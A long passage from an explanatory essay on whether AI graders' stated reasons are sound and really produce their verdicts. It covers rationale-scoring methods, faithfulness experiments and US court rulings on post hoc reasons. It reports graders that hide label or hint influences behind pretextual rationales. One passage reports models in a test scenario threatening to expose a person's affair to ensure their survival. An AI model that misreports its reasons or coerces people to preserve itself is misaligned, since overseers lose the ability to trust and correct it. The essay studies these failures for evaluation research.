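The last two columns are percentages of correct verdicts. An obvious explanation for the higher agreement on PPE-Preference is the source of the reference reasons. HelpSteer3's reasons came from human comments, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote PPE-Preference's reasons to fit the label. The graders, two of them from companies other than Google, agreed more with a model's explanation of people's choices than with an account based on people's own comments. The datasets differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some of the convergence is between models rather than towards the human reasons.

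The reply also applies only to tests that require the main reason. It can't justify requiring every reason humans listed, since even the best models recovered only about 40% of them.

A pass from a matching checker is therefore better evidence than a fail, because a rationale that passes contains a reason someone else also considered important, while one that fails may only be different. If several annotators left comments, comparing the rationale with each annotator's comments separately and keeping the best score would make it less likely that a good rationale fails for being different.

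Human critiques are often unavailable. Wang, Wang and colleagues had them for only about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, they trained a checker that uses the question, the responses and the grader's critique to predict the score that matching would have given. The checker needs no human critique when it is in use, but because it learned to predict agreement with human critiques, it can inherit the same bias against unusual reasons.

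### Examining the rationale itself

Sun and colleagues' method, DeCert, treats a grader's rationale as a certificate, an argument that should be enough to justify the verdict, so it doesn't compare the rationale with a reference explanation. The grader uses a fixed format in which, for each criterion, it makes an observation about each answer and then names a winner or a tie. DeCert scores the result from 0 to 1 on soundness, coverage and decision support.

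The first step is to split the rationale into single claims and record which claims rest on which. Suppose a user wants code that removes duplicates from a list without changing its order. A grader prefers A and reasons as follows:

1. B puts the items into a set.
2. Therefore B loses the original order.
3. Therefore A is better on correctness.

These claims form a graph whose arrows run from premises to conclusions and never loop. Each claim includes its criterion and any evidence the grader cited. The program that builds the graph must not add reasons the grader didn't give.

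Each claim j then receives two scores between 0 and 1. The first, g_j, measures how well the evidence supports its factual content, and the second, l_j, measures how well it follows from its premises. A plain observation has no premises, so its l_j is 1, and a pure inference adds no new facts, so its g_j is 1. DeCert multiplies the two and then passes any weakness down the chain:

v_j = g_j × l_j

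q_j = the lowest v among claim j and all the claims it rests on

Suppose B really uses a structure that keeps the order, and claim 1 gets a g of 0.2. Even if both inferences are perfect, all three claims end up with a q of 0.2, because good logic doesn't make up for a false premise.

For each criterion k, s_k is the lowest q among its claims, or 1 if the rationale makes no claims about it. Soundness combines these values using weights w_k that add up to 1:

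soundness = the product of s_k^(w_k) over all criteria

For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40. If the other criteria are faultless, soundness in the example is 0.2^0.40, or about 0.53. An empty rationale would get a perfect soundness score of 1, so soundness alone isn't enough.

To measure coverage, a separate model called the analyser lists up to six issues that should affect the choice. It sees the question, the answers and the criteria, but not the grader's rationale or verdict. Each issue t has an importance p_t from 1 to 3. A matcher then pairs issues with claims, using each claim at most once, and sets m_tj to 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none:

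coverage = the highest possible Σ (p_t × m_tj × q_j) / Σ p_t

Suppose the analyser finds one issue of importance 3 and another of importance 1. If the rationale fully addresses the first with a claim whose q is 0.9 and misses the second, coverage is 2.7/4, or about 0.68.

This list of issues works much like a reference explanation, although Sun and colleagues describe DeCert as free of them. Its advantage is that the analyser isn't given the correct verdict, so it can't invent reasons to fit it. But a valid reason that the analyser missed adds no coverage, just as a matcher gives no credit for a reason missing from a human list.

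### How far do the verified claims secure the verdict?

Decision support formalizes the strict idea of support introduced earlier. For each criterion, A's lead lies between −1, where B is clearly better, and 1, where A is clearly better. The verified claims narrow this to a range from L_k to U_k. A verified tie fixes the lead at 0, while a criterion with no verified comparison keeps the full range from −1 to 1. The guaranteed margin is the lowest weighted total that these ranges allow for the chosen answer:

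margin if the verdict is A = Σ (w_k × L_k)

margin if the verdict is B = −Σ (w_k × U_k)

decision support = (1 + margin) / 2

The paper combines the two cases into one formula, with v equal to 1 for A and −1 for B:

margin = v × Σ w_k (L_k + U_k)/2 − Σ w_k (U_k − L_k)/2

The first term uses the middle of each range, and the second subtracts half its width, so uncertainty always counts against the verdict.

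Suppose a grader chooses A in a coding comparison. Its verified claims show that A leads by at least 0.5 on each of the first three criteria and ties on clarity:

| Criterion | Weight | A's lead | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.40 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.200 |
| Instructions | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.100 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Guaranteed margin | | | 0.425 |

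The margin is positive, so A wins whatever the exact leads are, and decision support is about 0.71. If the rationale had left out clarity, B might have won that criterion outright, and the margin would drop to 0.275. If it had left out completeness too, the margin would be 0.325 − 0.35, or −0.025, and A's win would no longer be guaranteed, even though nothing in the rationale favoured B.

This rule can be too strict. If the rationale establishes only that A wins completely on correctness, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, even though most people would need to know little more to choose a working program over one that crashes. The format also lets a grader omit a criterion on which the answers don't differ, but the scoring rule treats the omission as a possible loss.

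The overall score is the cube root of soundness × coverage × decision support, so a rationale that scores 0 on one test gets 0 overall, even if it does well on the others. With an ordinary average, scores of 1, 1 and 0 would give 0.67.

An example from the paper shows why keeping the tests separate helps. The question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10^12 metres. Response A correctly gave about 6.62 hours. Response B divided by 3,600 instead of multiplying and got about five minutes. Two rationales favoured A. One identified the faulty conversion and scored 0.944 for soundness and 1 for both coverage and decision support, or 0.981 overall. The other called B's five minutes "factually correct" and favoured A mainly because A used the standard rounded speed of light. It also scored 1 for decision support, because its stated conclusions favoured A, but only 0.232 for soundness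 and 0.5 for coverage, or 0.488 overall.

### Can a weak model do the examining?

Sun and colleagues tested the scores by planting flaws in 2,000 judgments. They replaced real evidence with invented details, removed the parts that supported the verdict, or reversed the verdict without changing the reasons. A score counted as detecting a flaw if it fell by more than 0.05. The table gives the percentage of flaws each score detected.

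| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Missing reasons | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Reversed verdict | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Each score detects a different flaw, which supports using all three. But the overall score also produced false alarms. It fell by more than 0.05 in 16.5% of cases where the researchers added a true remark about a strength of the losing answer, and in 20.5% of cases where they added true but irrelevant details. A checker that lowers its score for an honest concession one time in six would be a harsh way to decide which verdicts count. The test is also easier than real use, because it compares each flawed judgment with its own original. A checker normally has only one version and must decide whether that version's score is too low.

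The analyser seems to be a more serious weakness. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, the same model that judged only 13 of the 49 critiques correctly without a reference. On 500 examples with human annotations, it found only 29% of the issues that people had identified. It listed an average of 3.5 issues per comparison, of which only 32%, or about one, were on the human list. The larger GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much and was more precise, at 42%, but it found only 30% of the human issues.

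These figures are less damaging than they look. First, people's lists are incomplete, as the objection from different valid reasons implies, so some of the other issues the analyser raised may be sound. Second, DeCert mostly avoids the broad question of whether a critique is good, which GPT-4o mini answered so badly. It checks whether an answer contains a particular feature, or whether one claim follows from another, and then uses a formula to weigh the results.

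The results on planted flaws fit this explanation. DeCert did best where the checker could look for a detail in the text or compare a verdict with its stated reasons. It did worst on missing reasons, where a model has to judge without help what should have mattered. DeCert therefore needs this hard judgment in fewer steps but still depends on it. Some claims about correctness also require it. To verify that Response B converted the speed of light wrongly, the checker has to do the conversion itself, and a checker that can't solve a problem may approve a confidently stated mistake about it.

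Fixed criteria also limit these checks. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that how much a quality matters depends on the comparison, so criteria and weights chosen in advance suit tasks with clear rules better than open conversation. DeCert's criteria for general questions are correctness, instruction-following, completeness and clarity. Empathy doesn't clearly fit any of these, though it is the reference reason for preferring the kinder reply in the case of the user whose presentation went badly.

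These errors do less harm because Sun and colleagues use the scores to rank judgments instead of setting a pass mark. When every judgment of a pair is correct, they train on the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments only if the scores differ by more than 0.25, so small scoring errors seldom matter. Graders trained this way came closer to the human reasons. Using the same scores to decide whether a verdict counts would require a cut-off, and a correct verdict would lose credit if its rationale was sound but scored just below it.

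## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the verdict?

A grader that always picks the first answer can still write a rationale that is true and justifies its choice, as in the egg example. The checks in the last section can't detect this. Sun and colleagues' method gave 0.981 out of 1 to the rationale citing the faulty conversion in the speed-of-light question. It would have given the same score if the grader had picked its answer only because that answer came first.

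Comparing the rationale with reference reasons has the same limit. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and run the grader again.

Checking whether the stated reasons support the verdict can still reveal some cases where something unstated helped to decide it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes graders that mark two answers against a list of criteria and then name a winner, even though each answer does better on some criteria and the list doesn't say which matter more. Suppose one travel plan keeps to the budget and the other includes every stop the user wanted. A grader that picks the cheaper plan must have given the budget more weight or relied on something else, but its marks don't show which. Even when the stated reasons are enough to settle the choice, something unstated may have helped to decide it.

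*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), like *C2-Faith*, uses "faithfulness" to mean that a model's reasoning supports its answer. Its scores show whether OpenAI's o3 found the reasoning a coherent justification for the answer.

Most language models write one word or piece of a word at a time, and each depends on the text so far. Reasons can therefore influence the verdict only if they come before it, and even then they may not. Developers often assume that reasons written first do produce the verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a generative reward model's verdict as derived from its critique. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports a counterexample from a diffusion model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When checking facts, the model fixed its verdict within the first few passes and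 filled in the justification afterwards, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. An ordinary model can't write its verdict early in this way, but it may already be much more likely to give one verdict than another before it starts on the reasons.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing one of three things:

- **Something irrelevant**, such as a label on an answer. The verdict should stay the same, or the rationale should mention the label.
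- **Something relevant**, such as an error in an answer. The reasons should change to fit, and so should the verdict if it depended on the error.
- **The reasons themselves.** If they produced the verdict, changing them should be able to change it.

### Changing something irrelevant

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as graders. For most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. They labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older summarizing software. After the grader gave its verdict, they told it that the labels had been swapped.

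The researchers compared three procedures. In the ordinary one, the grader gave a verdict and then explained it in two to four sentences. In the second, they told the grader to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, the grader first wrote notes on those four criteria, quoting the passages it relied on, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores determined the verdict. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed after the researchers corrected the labels.

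| Grader | Ordinary | Four criteria | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Without fixed evidence, roughly 75% to 85% of verdicts changed even though the summaries had not. Fixing the evidence cut this to between 5% and 22%. The researchers report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so the small differences between models mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop in all five models.

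The cause of the gap is less clear. A grader that calls the summaries equal both before and after the correction hasn't changed its verdict. With the labels hidden, graders that first fixed their evidence declared a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while ordinary graders almost never did, so some of the improvement could come from the additional ties. But graders using the four criteria also declared many ties (71% to 84%), and their verdicts changed about as often as those of ordinary graders, so ties can't be the whole explanation. The correction itself may also have affected the verdicts, because telling a model it was misinformed may prompt it to answer differently, whatever the labels were.

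Correct labels moved the ordinary graders' verdicts in the direction the researchers had predicted, but reversed labels hardly did, which is odd because the summaries were equivalent either way. The main measure of this movement is easy to misread. It is the share of all movement that went in the label's direction, so a shift of one percentage point can score as high as a shift of fifty.

The four criteria sometimes made verdicts more biased. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary procedure and by 9 to 14 under the four criteria. With fixed evidence, the shift was at most 2 points. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency reward an assertive tone. Another, simpler reason may be that the printed template for the four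 criteria puts the verdict before the explanation, so a grader could answer without first working through the criteria in writing.

A grader whose verdict changes with a label might still mention the label in its explanation. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six graders 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, labelled one text in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), and then swapped the labels. In the table, "shift" is how many percentage points more often the grader chose the first text when it had the newer label. "Mentions" is the percentage of rationales that referred to the label.

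| Grader | Factual: shift | Factual: mentions | Creative: shift | Creative: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth grader, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, but the labels never appear in its rationales. Since the labels changed that many verdicts, many of the rationales must leave out something decisive. In law, a stated reason that hides the real one is a pretext, although nothing here shows that the graders meant to hide anything.

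Gemma's and Qwen's rationales were more transparent for the factual texts, mentioning the labels more often than the labels changed the verdicts. These rationales may have been faithful, but they would do badly on a check for support, because the date on a label is a poor reason to prefer an explanation. A check for support alone would therefore penalize a grader for disclosing the label and pass one that left it out.

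All six graders, which date from 2024 or 2025, gave their verdicts before their reasons. The reasons therefore could not have caused the verdicts, though they could still be accurate descriptions of the causes.

Mentioning a feature in a rationale doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) compared the rationales of graders that preferred an answer with citations to those of graders that declared a tie. Some of the ties, especially those from GPT-5.5, also came with remarks about the citations. Counting words in rationales therefore isn't enough, and researchers also have to measure whether the feature changes the verdict.

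*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) challenged graders after they had given a verdict. Those that reversed it wrote mostly new justifications, which overlapped with the old ones by only 0.23 on average. The paper treats this as a sign of post hoc rationalization, but a grader that had found a real mistake would also need new reasons. It is more telling that appeals to authority reversed 74% of verdicts even though the answers stayed the same.

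### Changing something relevant

Sun and colleagues made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point about it, then checked whether the grader's rationale changed to match. For example, if an edit corrects the conversion in the speed-of-light answer, the rationale should no longer list the conversion as an error.

Training with their method, which rewards sound and well-supported rationales, raised the share of rationales that reflected the edit from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. For a Qwen model of the same size, the share that reflected the edit rose from 87.2% to 93.4%, and the share that repeated a false claim fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. Qwen's two shares before training add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales must have both reflected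 the edit and repeated a claim it had made false.

If a grader fails by criticizing an error that is no longer in the answer, the criticism can't have come from reading the answer carefully. Passing the test proves less, because a grader that picks the first answer and then looks for reasons will also find different reasons in an edited answer. A pass therefore shows that the reasons depend on the evidence, but it doesn't show that the verdict depends on the reasons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model reached its decision.

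Researchers can instead check whether the verdict changes after such an edit. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a small model write two responses, one that satisfied a rubric and one that violated it, and then had Qwen2.5-7B grade each. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the right direction 37.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 17.8% of the time. In the rest, both responses got the same verdict. A grader that tossed a coin would get 25% for each kind of change, so Qwen2.5-7B did only somewhat better than chance. If a grader's verdict is the same whether or not a response satisfies the rubric, the rubric can't have decided it, even if the rationale cites the rubric.

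The most direct version of this test removes the facts that the grader gave as its reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied it to language models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer held. For example, a model that rejected someone for poor kidney function should accept that patient if the edited record shows normal kidney results and nothing else rules the patient out.

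Three systems kept between about a third and a half of their rejections after the stated reasons for them were gone. GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 65.0% of cases, GPT-5 in 59.5%, and a specialized system called LLMMatch in 48.9%.

This is stronger evidence than a rationale that merely fails to update, but the model may have had another good reason that it didn't list, which would make its rationale incomplete rather than invented. Some edited records may also have contained contradictions missed by the language model that checked them. Even so, a patient who relied on the stated reasons would have been misled about what was needed to qualify.

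### Changing or removing the reasons

A blunt way to test whether reasons matter is to remove them. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had graders write a detailed explanation before each verdict, then had them give the verdict alone. For each of 650 questions, the graders compared every pair of six answers in both orders. The researchers measured how often swapping the order changed the preferred answer, and how many verdicts would have to change for all the preferences on a question to fit a single ranking.

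Without explanations, most graders became less consistent. The results varied more on the harder set, where the answers were close in quality. Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. The researchers conclude that weaker models need to write out their reasons and the strongest may not. But in their main results on the harder set, DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent than Qwen3-30B (46.7% of pairs were unstable, against 41.3%), so strength as a grader doesn't explain the difference between these two.

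The experiment suggests that writing reasons often affects the verdict. It doesn't show that the content of the reasons matters, because writing also gives the model more steps of computation. The researchers also didn't report how many individual verdicts changed, and two sets of verdicts can be equally consistent and still disagree with each other.

How much reasoning affects the verdict probably depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that graders usually reached the same verdict with and without reasoning on factual recall and short answers. Reasoning helped on mathematics and code, where a grader has to check each step, but it sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

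*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the verdicts small open graders gave when forced to answer at once with those they reached when free to write first. There were 924 pairs on which three Qwen3 graders would not have started with a verdict if left alone. When forced to, they chose the same position in both orders on 89.7% of these pairs, nearly always the first. When they could write first, this fell to 47.5%. Writing therefore changed many of these verdicts and removed about half of the position effect, but accuracy on these pairs stayed close to chance.

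By contrast, when the grader started with a verdict without being made to, the text that followed ended with the opposite verdict in only 0% to 5.5% of cases in samples from four models. This test can't show whether these first verdicts were usually well founded or the text mostly defended a choice the model had already made.

Cutting the reasons off partway gives a finer measure than removing them entirely. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) stops a model after each successive word or part of a word and measures how probable its eventual answer already is. If the reasoning has T such pieces, its causal importance is:

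CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k pieces, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are and is 0 when they are equal. If a grader gives Response A a probability of 0.95 throughout, the score is 0 and the written reasons added nothing. If the probability climbs from 0.5 to 0.95, the score is higher. The measure works best on a model that wasn't trained to do well on it, since *CRoS* (2026) found that rewarding this kind of dependence can lead models to write less informative reasoning.

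Researchers can also plant an error and see whether the model follows it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The mathematics questions used a different kind of error. The other two sets used the same five kinds, and each kind misled the model more often on the harder tasks.

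If graders behave similarly, their stated reasons may have little effect on easy verdicts but influence hard ones. But a model that recovers from an error planted in its reasoning may have either ignored that reasoning or checked it carefully. Jia and Mu used a second language model to tell which had happened. Among the cases where Gemma didn't follow the error, the share that the second model classified as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how its instructions were worded, so only the share of wrong answers is reliable.

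Tests that insert artificial errors may also understate how much reasons matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found that models often ignored sentences that the researchers had written or copied from elsewhere. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model had produced them at that point in its reasoning.

The researchers therefore recommend resampling, in which the model rewrites its reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards. They keep the versions in which the idea in that sentence never comes back, and compare the outcomes with the original ones. In one scenario, models threatened to expose a person's affair and wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. Removing that idea barely changed how often they made the threat, while removing sentences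 that planned it had a larger effect.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested a grader that compresses its reasoning into a series of internal vectors, which people cannot read, instead of words. When the researchers changed one criterion in the rubric, the grader's preference moved by 4.58 on the log-odds scale towards the answer that the new criterion favoured. They then restored the original rubric but supplied the reasoning produced under the changed one. The preference still moved by 2.75, enough to raise an undecided grader's probability of preferring that answer from 50% to about 94%. This result, averaged over 398 pairs, is good evidence that a grader's verdict can depend on the content of its reasoning.

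A model's final answer can also contradict its written reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured reasoning models to give up correct answers. Qwen3-32B did so on 12.0% of questions in one test, and in about half of those cases (95% interval: 39% to 62%) its reasoning still reached the correct answer when its final answer first changed. Anyone with access to the reasoning could catch this mismatch, but a short explanation written afterwards to fit the final answer would hide it.

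### When a hidden influence chooses the reasons

A rationale can produce the verdict and still leave out the most important influence. Macar and colleagues showed how, using exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made a reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each question, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint, gave the model the first part of that reasoning and let it continue.

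The more of the earlier reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the suggested answer, even though the hint had been removed. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from one bad step. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, was 30% less common when there was a hint. The reasoning did lead to the answer, but the hint had influenced what the model recalled and when it stopped to check.

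The researchers found a similar pattern in a task closer to grading, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, so such a remark could be a real cause of the decision. But the name affected how often the model made particular remarks. A rejected applicant could therefore receive a reason that was true, relevant and decisive, but that the model might not have raised under another name.

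Removing or changing the reasons can't reveal this problem, because the verdict does depend on them, so the researcher has to change the name instead. Hidden influences can affect a grader that uses tools in more ways, because it also chooses what to investigate. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) distinguishes cases where a misleading cue led such a grader to skip a decisive check from cases where the grader asserted facts that its own observations didn't support. A skipped check is harder to notice, because everything in the rationale may be true.

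Asking models to disclose what influenced them has not solved this. In the experiments by Turpin and colleagues from 2023, mentioned earlier, models left hidden cues out of their reasoning, but those models were much weaker than today's and had little or no training in long reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models also usually left out the hints they had used, often disclosing them less than 20% of the time. Jia and Mu reviewed such studies and concluded that reasoning models disclose more than other models, but still far from everything.

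*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested disclosure more directly by inserting text into the private reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, measuring whether their answers changed, and then asking the models to explain those answers. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it. This matters for graders that reason privately and then write a separate rationale, because a checker may see only the rationale.

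Researchers can also look inside the grader, but this hasn't settled the question either. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced how five open models rate texts. They found that a small set of internal components carried much of the judgment across different tasks, and other components then turned it into a number or a label. The prompts asked for a rating without written reasons, so a model can form a judgment without them, but we don't know whether it relies on the same components after writing reasons.

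*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reversed verdicts by changing a grader's internal signals. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove the grader normally uses those signals to decide.

### Making the verdict depend on the evidence

Even without a perfect test, developers can design the procedure so that the stated reasons determine the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal and colleagues tried to do this by making the grader commit to its notes before giving any scores, so that it couldn't choose a winner and then rewrite the notes to match.

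The grader can still choose which notes to write. In the printed template, the labels appear beside the summaries while the grader collects its evidence, so a label could influence which passages the grader quotes. The experiment with hints shows that such influence can be spread in small amounts across many reasonable steps. Removing the labels before grading would be a simpler remedy, but it wouldn't work for length or tone, which can't be removed without changing the answer.

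A grader's criteria can also shift between comparisons. Feng and colleagues had graders write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced the number of unstable pairs by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a single ranking by 11.0%, probably because graders without a fixed rubric emphasize different qualities depending on which answers to the same question they see. Writing the rubric in advance also makes it harder to adjust the criteria to favour one answer.

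A grader with good evidence and a fixed standard may still not follow them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes graders that listed evidence on both sides and then ruled for one side, even though their instructions let them answer that the evidence conflicted. The researchers tried to use the probabilities of the possible verdicts to measure how close the decision had been. They couldn't, because the grader's reasoning had already settled the verdict by the time the grader wrote it.

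A program can close this last gap by calculating the verdict from the grader's findings. The clinical-trial researchers built such a system. It decides eligibility by applying formal rules to facts about the patient, so the conditions it reports are the ones that decided the case. If the record changes so that those conditions no longer hold, the decision changes too. An essay grader could do the same by scoring each criterion and leaving a program to apply published weights.

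This guarantees only that the verdict follows from the recorded findings. A language model still produces those findings, and a student's name could lower the score for clarity just as it could have lowered the overall mark. Someone would have to submit the same essay under another name to detect that.

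## What do courts do with a decision whose stated reasons fail?

In the United States, a court will usually refuse to uphold a government agency's decision if the agency's stated reasons fail, even when better reasons exist. But an appeals court will usually uphold a lower court's correct judgment, whatever reasons the lower court gave. Judges explain the difference by the kind of question each decision answers, and graders have to answer both kinds.

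### Agencies must rely on the reasons they gave

The rule for agencies comes from the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). A utility company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to reorganize. While the SEC was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the latest plan, those shares would become ordinary shares in a new company and have a book value of about $1.16 million.

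The SEC approved the plan only after a change that made the managers give up their shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It found no dishonesty and accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price. It imposed the condition because, it said, the courts already forbade managers to trade in their company's shares in this position. The Supreme Court said the courts had established no such rule.

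By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument. They said that managers largely control the timing and terms of a reorganization, and that the SEC knew from long experience how dangerous this could be. The Court agreed that Congress had given the SEC power to act on such grounds. But the SEC had not acted on them, and the Court would judge its order only on the grounds it had given, so the Court sent the case back to the SEC.

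Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, thought the SEC's grounds were already clear and complained that the majority was only making it "use more words". Later events partly supported him. The SEC took no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, according to *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the appeal court's 1946 decision in the same dispute. That decision overturned the order again, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier. In the end the managers lost the extra value of their shares, but this time the SEC had adopted the reasoning that justified the result.

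An agency can also fail by not explaining the choice that mattered most. In the Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), large trucking companies under pressure from a union were refusing to exchange freight with small Nebraska carriers. The Interstate Commerce Commission could order the large companies to stop refusing or license a new company to carry the freight. It licensed a new company without explaining why it preferred that remedy.

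In court, the Commission's lawyers argued that an order to the large companies would not have worked. The Court answered that the Commission had never found this, and that courts may not accept lawyers' "post hoc rationalizations" for what an agency did. It added that the evidence would not have supported such a finding.

The Supreme Court took the same approach in 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. v. State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co.* The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had withdrawn a rule that required new cars to protect passengers automatically, with airbags or self-fastening seat belts. The Court held that the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal. Justice William Rehnquist disagreed with part of the ruling but accepted that the agency had given no explanation at all for abandoning airbags. He noted that the agency could still withdraw the whole rule if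 it found a rational explanation.

In State Farm, the second decision produced a different result. A later Justice Department brief says that the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. In Chenery, the second decision reached the same result as the first, with better reasons. A reviewer who sees only that the reasons are bad can't know in advance whether a new decision will change the result.

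In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation many people who had come to the country as children. The administration first said the programme was illegal, and only later defended the decision on policy grounds. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (Eidelson, 2021) stresses that the Court faulted the administration for presenting a choice as a legal necessity and refused to consider the later policy reasons. Eidelson had been co-counsel for some of the challengers.

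The later reasons in Regents came from the head of the department, not just from lawyers. The department could make a new decision for new reasons, but it could not use those reasons to defend the old one.

The most recent of these cases, the Supreme Court's *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), shows how far the rule extends. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had barred the former head of a Michigan bank from banking and fined him $125,000 for mishandling loans. It blamed him for three kinds of harm to the bank: a $30,000 write-off, $6.4 million in other loan losses, and the costs of investigating and managing the problem.

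An appeals court found that the FDIC had used the wrong legal test of causation. Under the right test, he was responsible for the $30,000 and part of the $6.4 million, but not for the other costs. The appeals court upheld the penalties anyway, because it thought the evidence supported them. The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion, because the FDIC had never considered whether so much less harm deserved the same punishment, and Congress had left that question to the FDIC.

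### Courts may rely on reasons the lower court missed

Courts are much more lenient when they review a lower court's decision. The Supreme Court case *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937) concerned a taxpayer who had received preferred shares as a dividend and sold them three months later for $53,371.50. The tax commissioner decided that Gowran owed another $5,831.67, and the government changed its explanation twice during the case.

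The commissioner first treated the sale as the company redeeming the shares. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that theory but upheld the tax bill on the ground that the dividend itself was taxable. The Supreme Court rejected that ground because a statute exempted such dividends. But it accepted a theory the government had first raised on appeal, that the whole sale price was taxable income because Gowran had paid nothing for the shares.

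In Gowran, the Court said that an appeal court must uphold a correct decision even if the lower court gave a wrong reason. It applied this rule to both the commissioner and the Board, so their bad reasons didn't matter if the tax was due. The commissioner is a government official, so the difference between Gowran and Chenery can't simply be that one is for judges and the other for officials.

The Court still had to treat Gowran fairly when it relied on a new reason, so it let him ask for a chance to prove additional facts. He might have presented the case differently if he had known which theory he had to answer.

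Chenery explains how the two rules fit together. If an appeal court can establish that a judgment is correct, it would be wasteful to send the case back for the lower court to reach the same result again. But if the result depends on a disputed fact that only a jury may decide, and no jury has decided it, the appeal court can't decide it instead, however confident it is about what the jury would have said. For the same reason, a court can't make a policy choice that Congress left to an agency.

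The result therefore depends on whether the reviewing court can answer the question itself. The tax Gowran owed had one right answer, which followed from the statute and the agreed facts. But several penalties might be reasonable for a banker facing a lifetime ban, and the FDIC is legally responsible for choosing one after considering the circumstances. If the FDIC's reasons fail, the court therefore can't uphold the ban by working out the one correct penalty, because there isn't one.

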